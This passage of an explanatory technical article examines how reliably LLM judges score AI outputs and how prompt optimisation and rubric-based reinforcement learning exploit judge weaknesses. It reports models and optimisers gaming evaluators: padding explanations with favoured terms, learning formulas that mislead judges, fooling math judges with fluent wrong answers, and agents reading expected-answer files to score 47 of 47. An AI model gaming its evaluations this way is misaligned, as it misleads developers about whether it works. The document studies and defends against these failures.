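where each term is an average reference score. The judge's recovery was 21.0%, so picking its favourite answer captured about a fifth of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. It also gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs, which left many choices to chance.

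The overall correlation is higher because some questions are easier than others. Suppose two reports on an easy question deserve 90 and 80, and two on a hard question deserve 50 and 40. If a judge gives the first two 85 and the last two 45, its scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the right scores, but they don't show which report on either question is better.

In Landesberg's data, differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Based on these shares, differences between answers to the same question contribute only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that couldn't rank answers to the same question could still have had a correlation of about 0.41.

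Landesberg compared five other judges on 500 of the questions.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a question | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's correlation fell when measured within questions, but the best judge still captured most of the possible gain, so the 21.0% is not a general limit. It may not even be typical of GPT-5, which reached 79.8% in a smaller test on 40 questions. The choice of questions alone does not easily explain that difference.

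Validation results depend as much on the set of answers used as on the judge. When Landesberg included deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2% with the same judge. A developer who validates a judge on a mixture of excellent and terrible reports will overestimate how well it can choose between two similar versions.

Calibration does not solve this problem. Converting scores to a better scale without changing their order raised the overall correlation by an average of about 23% across the five judges but left recovery almost unchanged. The earlier method of fitting a curve to a trusted rater's grades can correct an average score, but a curve that only rises can't separate two answers with the same score.

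Asking the judge to compare answers directly helped when there were only two. On 7,000 pairs, pairwise judging cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflated both recovery figures. Still, when separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, pairwise judging chose correctly 78.5% of the time.

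Pairwise judging lost this advantage when there were four answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, recovery on 100 questions was 12.3% when the judge compared all six possible pairs and 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. For GPT-5, the figures on 40 questions were 68.6% and 79.8%. The samples are small, but the results are reason enough to test pairwise judging with the number of candidates a developer actually has.

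A release gate compares averages over many questions, so even a judge that scores most pairs as ties can identify the better version if it is right more often than wrong on the rest. The developer needs to know whether the judge's average preference between versions matches that of careful readers. The overall correlation is the wrong evidence for this use too, because it can reflect differences in question difficulty, which cancel out when every version answers the same questions.

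### Revising prompts for law exams

Developers can also have a language model revise the assistant's instructions based on the judge's comments. If the score then rises, the gain could come from better answers, the judge's bias or luck. Having the same judge grade answers to new questions reduces the part due to luck, and having a different judge grade them reduces the part due to bias specific to the first judge. Developers can detect a bias that both judges share only by comparing their scores with a more trusted reference, such as expert grades or a fixed check in code.

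Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, ran the first two checks on questions from Swiss law exams. They optimised prompts separately for a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Each of six rounds had four steps:

1. A model answered 60 questions with the current prompt, and the judge graded the answers.
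2. The same model reviewed the answers that scored lower than under the original prompt and described what was wrong with the new one.
3. It edited the prompt to fix those faults.
4. The judge graded answers to 240 other questions, and the prompt with the best average went into the next round.

The final test used 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt in points out of 100.

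| Model answering | Optimised for lenient judge: lenient score | Optimised for lenient judge: strict score | Optimised for strict judge: strict score | Optimised for strict judge: lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

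Every prompt raised the scores from both judges, so the gains can't come entirely from luck or from one judge's quirks. For three of the four models, the strict judge's scores rose more with the prompt optimised for the lenient judge than with the one optimised for the strict judge. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to general advice on structuring an answer, while the strict judge's criticisms led to narrow rules, including one about which articles of the criminal code to leave out of a defamation case.

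The experiment can't rule out a bias that the two judges share. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed ten answers with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals. All ten were also longer, and because they were chosen for their large gains, they are a poor sample of the rest. The prompts probably improved some answers, but no independent legal experts graded them, so nobody knows how many of the extra points a law examiner would have awarded.

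A score that combines judges might be harder to exploit. In a further test with one model, Elganayni and colleagues optimised the lowest score from three judges and gained only 0.79 points, with standard errors of about half a point on the scores before and after. They think the judges' conflicting criticisms made a better prompt hard to find, so the small gain is weak evidence that the combined score was harder to exploit.

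### Revising a research agent

The closest published case to the report-writing assistant is an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the agent's two prompts. A report scored zero if its answer was wrong. Otherwise, its score combined four measures: whether the cited links existed in the collection, whether the sources were relevant, whether they supported the claims, and whether the citations were numbered correctly. LLM judges assessed relevance and support.

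On the 24 tasks used to choose between prompts, the winning prompt raised the average score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 tasks about other topics, the gain was 0.079. A developer who relied on the first figure would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

Lumer and colleagues conclude that most of the exaggeration came from choosing between prompts on a small sample with a noisy judge, and that the memorised answers did not raise the score. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, yet it gained only 0.090 on those questions, barely more than on unfamiliar topics.

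The size of the exaggeration fits this explanation. On the 500 tasks, the change in score per task had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. If the six revisions the optimiser tried were equally good, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.08 better than it was by chance. The actual exaggeration averaged 0.106 over three runs of the whole procedure.

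The remaining gain appears to be partly real. On new topics, it ranged from 0.079 to 0.130 across the three runs. The share of links that existed in the collection, which code can check without a judge, rose from 0.827 to 0.913. On the 12 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 also graded, its scores rose more than those of the original OpenAI judges. The agent also had plenty of room to improve, and still does. Its score for whether sources supported its claims rose from 0.527 to 0.622, and 147 of the 500 tasks scored lower overall than before.

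The optimiser also did worse when it received a single number instead of separate comments on links, relevance and support. With the single number, the chosen prompts scored 0.021 below the original prompt on new topics, although they had looked better during optimisation; with separate comments, they scored 0.075 above it. Each figure averages only two runs, but the difference makes sense, since a model can fix broken links only if the feedback identifies them as the problem.

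### A clear case of gaming

In the law and research studies, at least some of the improvement was probably genuine. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which the improvement was not genuine. A system reviewed contract clauses for violations and explained its decisions, and a judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. An automatic optimiser then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with standard wording full of terms that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying violations did not change.

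The test sets for this kind of review had fewer than 20 cases each, so the percentages are rough. The pattern is still clear, because a separate measure stayed flat while the judge's score more than tripled. Nobody had given the optimiser the terms that the judge rewarded. It found them because using them was an easier way to raise the score than reviewing contracts better.

In the same project, a software bug led the optimiser to make the system worse. The bug had marked some real violations as acceptable, so the system lost points for correctly noticing that a contract lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The error was in the reference labels rather than the judge's assessment of the text, but an optimiser adapts to both kinds of error in the same way.

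In extreme cases, a text can earn high marks by doing little more than claiming to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026), which is about training on judge scores, regraded such responses without giving credit for bare claims, and their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

### Revising tables with a weak judge

Revision can also fail without any gaming, when the judge's feedback contains too little useful information. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML. The same model then compared each result with the picture, gave it a score and listed errors for the next attempt to use. Each table went through a first attempt and seven revisions.

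Kim used a measure called TEDS to compare every attempt with a correct version that neither the generator nor the judge could see. TEDS counts the edits needed to turn one table's structure and contents into the other's and converts the count to a similarity between 0 and 1. Unlike a judge, it always gives the same result for the same pair of tables.

On 476 financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 on the first attempt to 0.772 on the last. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the average barely changed (+0.002), although 20.6% of the tables improved and 25.7% got worse.

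The revisions produced some better tables, but the judge could not reliably identify them. Choosing the best of the eight attempts for every financial table would have raised similarity by 0.019 over the first attempt. Choosing the attempt with the highest judge score lowered it by 0.006 to 0.018, depending on how ties were broken. For the varied documents, the judge's choices raised similarity by 0.005 to 0.007, out of a possible 0.026. The judge gave tied scores to 49% of pairs of different attempts at the same financial table, and often changed its scores when it graded the same table again.

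Kim then tested whether the judge's comments had caused the damage. On 99 financial tables, the generator received only a general instruction to improve its last attempt, and similarity fell by the same amount. The generator was apparently rewriting tables that were already correct. In a separate experiment without feedback, Kim told it to preserve the existing structure unless the picture clearly required a change. This cut severe losses from 17 of the 476 financial tables to 4 but did not improve average quality.

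These results point to a weak signal rather than gaming. Gaming would require the revisions to exploit something the judge rewarded, but the loss was the same without the judge's comments. Bias also played some part. In one example, the judge objected to a section label in an ordinary cell, and the generator turned it into a heading across the whole table. This is common in HTML, but it departed from the dataset's conventions and lowered the similarity score.

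The size of the loss is less certain than its cause. When Kim later repeated the revisions without feedback or the instruction to preserve structure, the average loss almost disappeared. People did not rate the tables, so some tables that lost points for breaking the dataset's conventions may have been just as useful to a reader.

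## Training a system against a judge

A developer can also use the judge's scores to train the assistant, which changes the model's parameters instead of its instructions. When the scores come from a rubric, the method is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. Developers use it for open-ended tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice. A training run compares many thousands of answers and reinforces whatever scored well, so it can find flaws in a judge that a few rounds of prompt revision would miss.

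### One training step

In these rubrics, a criterion's weight is positive for something an answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The usual procedure repeats five steps over thousands of questions:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. The judge marks each criterion as true or not true of each answer.
3. A formula turns the marks into one reward per answer.
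4. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ|wₖ|,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as true and 0 if not. Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative weights.

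Suppose a rubric for the report-writing assistant gives a weight of 3 to citing a source for every figure, 1 to answering the question in the opening paragraph, and −2 to stating a figure that its source contradicts. A report that meets the first two criteria but contains a contradicted figure earns (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or about 0.67. If the judge misses the false figure because it cannot open the source, the report earns (3 + 1 + 2) / 6, or 1.

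The common training algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) carries out step 4 by computing

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation,

and the size of A determines how strongly the update favours an answer. If three reports earn 0.50 and a fourth earns 0.70, the fourth has an A of 1.73. It would have the same A if it had earned 0.51. Once a model's reports on a question are about equally good, a tiny bias in the judge can therefore steer the update as strongly as a real difference in quality.

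### The reference score rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training pushes a flawed score higher. They used reward models, which are language models trained to output a score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model supplied the reference score instead. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between answers in 100,000 pairs. They then optimised answers against a small model's score while tracking the large model's score. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

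Two formulas fitted the reference score. For best-of-n selection it was

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β ln d).

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α reflects how quickly the reference score improves at first, and β reflects how quickly exploitation cancels the improvement. With best-of-n selection, the reference score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell when the reference score has peaked.

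Larger proxy models and more training comparisons led to better reference scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find, in theory and experiments, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 12%.

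The same rise and fall occurs with rubrics. In the undefended training runs in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the score from a stronger judge on medical questions peaked at 31% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%.

### New credits that a panel rejected

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, studied where the extra reward comes from. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in two pairs of runs, one on about 12,500 medical questions and the other on 19,800 science questions. The runs in each pair differed only in the judge, with one using GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and the other using the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

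A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not at the previous check. They then computed the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

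| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The 65% applies only to new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the model's final score was false. The share can rise because false credits become more common or because genuine improvements run out. A lack of further genuine improvements certainly played a part. In the weak judge's medical run, the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving, while the weak judge's own reward kept rising.

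HealthBench, an outside test made up of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. By this measure, training with the weak judge still improved the model overall, but stopping around step 200 would have produced a better one.

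The weak judge's score would not have shown the developer when to stop training, because it was highest at or near the end of each run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no panel. The model answers each question with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

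Larger models did not exploit a judge more than smaller ones in the sizes tested. With the weak medical judge, versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised to about the same extent.

### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. A language model described why the training judge had gone wrong in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented.

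| Kind of error | Share | What the judge did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some | The criterion asks for a drug's benefits and side effects, and the report gives only the benefits |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it | The criterion asks why a trial ended early, and the report mentions only that it did |
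| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepted a related claim or the right topic in place of the exact claim | The criterion asks for five-year survival, and the report discusses survival in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. The two judges therefore seem to have the same weaknesses to different degrees. A report that briefly mentions every topic a rubric might cover could benefit from all three types of error.

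### Better rubric scores, worse answers

A more accurate judge solved only part of the problem. For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The panel's majority verdict reversed in this way on 304 of the 432 questions that remained after excluding ties.

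The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The other three runs followed the same pattern. A strong judge reduced the loss of overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. But even in the run with the smallest loss, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

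Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics is the cause. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each asked the judge to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, in the second. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

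Presence criteria can reward accuracy. About half the total weight was for specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and an answer can meet such a criterion only by stating the fact. But the rubric seldom deducts points for a false statement elsewhere in the answer, so adding more claims rarely lowers the score.

Longer answers could be less reliable even if the model is no less accurate per claim. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are wrong, independently of one another. An answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer 2.75 times as long, with 55 claims, has a 67% chance. The correlations in the study fit this. When the model's answers to the same question met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly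 changed (−0.01). The panel also scored factual correctness by the number of errors, giving 5 for one or two and 3 for three or four, so a longer answer can lose points without a higher error rate.

### How far this evidence goes

The evidence on cause is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to train a second model on rebalanced rubrics, and they ran each setting only once. They see the smaller losses on HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76% of the weight, as consistent with their explanation. This adds little support, because the model was not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free graders were not given them, so the balance of those rubrics cannot explain why the ratings fell less.

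The graders without rubrics were also prompted to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many readers of medical advice would agree with that standard, but it favours the untrained model, whose answers are shorter.

The reference graders are all language models, and the researchers checked their verdicts against about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per subject from human experts. The panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79 and 81 out of 100. The strong training judge scored 80 in both subjects, so these labels do not show that any panel member grades criteria better than it does. Some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The weak judge scored about 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so the case against its credits is stronger. The experts labelled only individual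 criteria and did not choose the better of two complete answers, so the 78.4% figure was not checked against human judgments.

A reference judge can be fooled along with the training judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which also served as the reference. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others gave a score directly. The two kinds agreed with the reference to a similar degree on a fixed test set, but behaved very differently as training rewards. Models trained with the direct judges showed the familiar pattern of rising rewards and then falling reference scores.

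Models trained with the reasoning judges also earned high reference scores. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned a formula that misled judges without doing what the user asked. The formula also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A falling reference score is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising one is weaker evidence of real improvement, so someone has to read the answers as well.

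### Planting biases in a judge

In ordinary training, developers don't know in advance which of a judge's biases the model will find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment in which the researchers plant a known bias. One judge gives an ordinary rubric score, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer has a single feature the researchers chose. The model trains on the sum, while the researchers track the rubric score separately.

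The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four features on two kinds of task, instruction following and the health questions from HealthBench. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

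| Planted feature | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases that bless the user | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| A specific layout | Step 301 | Not exploited |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The model exploited a feature sooner if the feature was initially more common in good answers relative to bad ones. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is 1 if a feature is equally common in good and bad answers and below 1 if it is rarer in good ones. The ratios were 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise and between 0.91 and 1.09 for the three runs with the earliest exploitation. In those three runs, training probably reinforced the planted words and blessings at first as a by-product of reinforcing good answers. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same in the runs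 repeated with bonuses from 0.3 to 1.0.

The researchers think the model did not exploit the remaining two features because it almost never produced them for that kind of task, and reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes writes. The layout was also difficult for this model, which produced it in only 66% of attempts even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

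Exploitation that emerged late in training did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary rubric training and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. On an instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. A developer who inspected the two self-praise runs at step 400 and found no problem could easily have let them continue. On health questions, the runs with planted words and with blessings did less harm, and both models still scored slightly above the untrained one.

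CHERRL is better evidence of how a model finds a bias than of how often this happens in practice. A planted bonus is large and all-or-nothing, whereas a real judge may have many small, overlapping biases. The reference score comes from the ordinary judge, which has biases of its own.

### A factuality reward that pays for padding

Rewarding an assistant for true statements seems safer than rewarding it for coverage, but the details of the formula matter. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained models with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. One of these methods, FactGRPO, splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence for each one and computes

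r = S / (1 + T) + λ₁ ln(1 + S) + λ₂J,

where T is the number of claims, S is the number that the evidence supports, and J is an LLM judge's rating of relevance. The two λ values set how much weight the extra terms have. In the published code, λ₁ is zero.

The first term counts every supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. If a biography makes ten claims and five are false, the term is 5/11, or 0.45. If the model adds ten true statements about the city where the person was born, the term rises to 15/21, or 0.71, although all five errors remain. The relevance rating is supposed to prevent this, but Amatya and colleagues found that the first term dominated it. They found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims.

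They describe this as reward hacking, but their figures are stronger evidence of a flaw in the reward than of a model learning to exploit it. For every method that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained irrelevant claims, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. Its biographies also contained slightly fewer claims than the untrained model's. The training run was much shorter than the original, so a model trained for longer might have learned to add padding.

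Another of the five methods, FAITH, had the opposite problem. Its training favoured short answers, and its biographies averaged 0.6 claims each. It had the highest share of supported claims of any method because it made so few. Rewarding accuracy alone can favour an assistant that omits most of what the user asked for, while rewarding coverage can encourage padding.

### When the catch rate falls

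A release gate needs a judge with known error rates, and training a system against the judge can change those rates. The clearest measurements come from school mathematics, where researchers can check every answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports on small models trained on the verdicts of judges that saw a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer. The table shows three judges from the same family, each used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

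| Judge's parameters | Catch rate before training | Catch rate late in training | Model's accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 78% | 46% | 61%, 61% |
| 3 billion | 64% | 22% | 61%, 59% |
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 2% | 61%, 43% |

The model fooled larger judges less, but every judge's catch rate fell. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the training method could improve accuracy. The wrong solutions were usually fluent. In one, every step was correct except the final sum, which gave 31 instead of 41.

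Using one judge for training and another for the gate reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families, which were not used in training, also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. That share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model.

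Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, about 84% of its answers were correct before training, and after training the judge's acceptance rate was only about 9 points above the true accuracy. Even so, the failure rate based on the judge's verdicts would have been roughly 8% when the true rate was about 16%, so a gate with a 10% limit on the reported rate would have passed the model. This result comes from a single run.

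Landesberg and Narayan call this kind of change a transport failure. It can happen even when the test questions stay the same, so reusing the 200 prompts does not protect against it.

An earlier example showed that a version of the report-writing assistant can pass the gate when its bad reports are harder to recognise. The same gate can also block a version that is better. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured how far training lowers the catch rate of a judge that reads long research reports. Suppose the current version fails on 15% of reports. The judge starts with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and a version passes if the judge flags fewer than 9.4% of its reports. The developer trains two successors, one that writes better reports and one that is no better but writes more convincing bad reports, which lowers the judge's catch rate to 30%.

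| Version | Truly unacceptable | Catch rate | Flagged | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 15% | 70% | 14.75% | Blocked |
| Better reports | 12% | 70% | 12.8% | Blocked |
| More convincing reports | 15% | 30% | 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 8.75% | Ships |

With 5,000 judged reports, the third version would pass more than nine times in ten, even though its errors had only become harder to detect. The gate would block the version that had improved.

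## Designing a gate that accurate reports pass

The gate in the last example shipped the wrong version because its judge caught only 30% of that version's bad reports. A judge catches more bad reports when it can check each report against the material the report should agree with.

### Showing the judge the evidence

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges on claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported, once with the source text and once without it. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges with very different prices scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it, so a developer should supply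 sources before paying for a better judge.

Evidence also matters when a system revises its work in response to a judge, as the report-writing assistant might after a failed gate. In the main revision experiment, two open models had written 1,080 responses to requests with constraints such as length, format and keywords. A judge commented on each response, the model revised it once, and a program counted the constraints it met. In a control condition, the model received only an instruction to revise, without a judge's comments. Kumar and colleagues ran similar tests on factual questions and arithmetic.

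| | Constraints met | Factual questions right | Arithmetic problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After comments from a judge without the evidence | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After comments from a judge with the evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After an instruction to revise, with no judge | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a program reported the actual failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

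With the uninformed judge's comments, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. Without a judge, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The comments barely changed the number of repairs, but they made the models break many more constraints they had already met.

The fall to 70% comes from a judge that saw neither the request nor its constraints, a harsher setup than most real gates. When the judge in a follow-up test saw the request with the constraints removed, as if they were in a separate company policy, the share of constraints met still fell by 8 points. The rise to 88% is weaker evidence that informed comments help, because the models did almost as well with no comments. A different informed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points.

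A judge can work from excerpts of the sources. When Kumar and colleagues showed it only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source. It also made slightly more false complaints, 3.7 per error-free answer instead of 3.4. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.4 to 2.9, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

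Giving a judge more material can make it worse. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, apparently because the judge treated differences from the reference as errors. Developers should therefore be wary of giving the judge a reference report, even though lists of what an adequate report should contain helped in the study by Han and colleagues.

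These tests used answers and summaries much shorter than a research report. With about 117 claim-source pairs per report, as in the Qwen reports described earlier, 200 reports would need more than 23,000 checks. The false complaints are a greater obstacle than the number of checks. Pooling three runs of the judge inflated their number, but a gate that rejected a report after any complaint would still reject most accurate reports.

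### Fixed checks and the order of the judge's answer

Ordinary code can make some checks without false complaints of this kind. It can test whether a link opens, whether a quoted sentence appears on the linked page, and whether the log records the assistant opening all 40 studies it claims to have read. Wahi recommends that a failed check always override a judge's approval.

In Wahi's project, an automatic optimiser was revising a judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to those of human reviewers, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software could not read, so the software recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty prompt. A person noticed the mistake, but checking the format of the judge's output would have stopped the system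 from adopting the prompt.

Wahi also recommends planting a test case that no system can pass honestly, such as one whose reference answer is deliberately wrong. A perfect score is then a sign of cheating. In early tests, agents found files containing the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47, including on a case whose expected answer was absurd. With the files removed, the score was 68%.

Over about 50 rounds of prompt revision, the fixed checks logged 13 rejections or reversals, six of them because a change had lowered the pass rate. Wahi does not report how many bad changes got through. Such checks take almost no resources to run, but they cannot test whether a source supports a conclusion.

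Changing the order of the judge's answer is just as easy. In a separate test, Wahi had a judge rate the code in 54 software repositories from 1 to 5. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric produced no improvement. Requiring the judge to write its rationale before its score then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, with the same rubric. A model that gives the score first may write the rationale only to justify that score.

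That gain amounts to five repositories, from 23 to 28. Even if no repository changed for the worse, a gain this large would have about a 6% chance of arising by luck. The original prompt matched 25, so the gain over it is only three. People scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned on those scores labelled the other 39. Writing the rationale first is worth doing because it takes almost no extra work, but this test is poor evidence of how much it helps.

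### Rubrics that penalise false claims and credit disclosed gaps

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that is missing from its rubric. If an assistant should get credit for admitting that it could not open a study, the rubric has to include a criterion for that.

For the request to review 40 studies, a criterion could have three outcomes:

- The report earns 3 points if the log shows that the assistant read all 40 studies.
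- It earns 2 points if the assistant read fewer and the report states how many.
- It fails if the log contradicts the report.

If an assistant has read only 25 of 40 studies, the gate should score its report higher for admitting this than for hiding it. A report based on all 40 should score higher still, or the assistant would gain nothing by reading the other 15.

Other designs penalise particular faults. Roy and colleagues give a judge a list of signs that an answer is exploiting a rubric, including invented citations, elaborate formatting around thin content, and constant vagueness meant "to avoid any verifiable claim". The last item addresses the loophole of hedging everything. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) evaluates a research agent with stricter criteria, which automatically reject a response for a factual error on a serious topic such as news or history. But the report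 warns that accuracy in long reports is difficult and expensive to validate.

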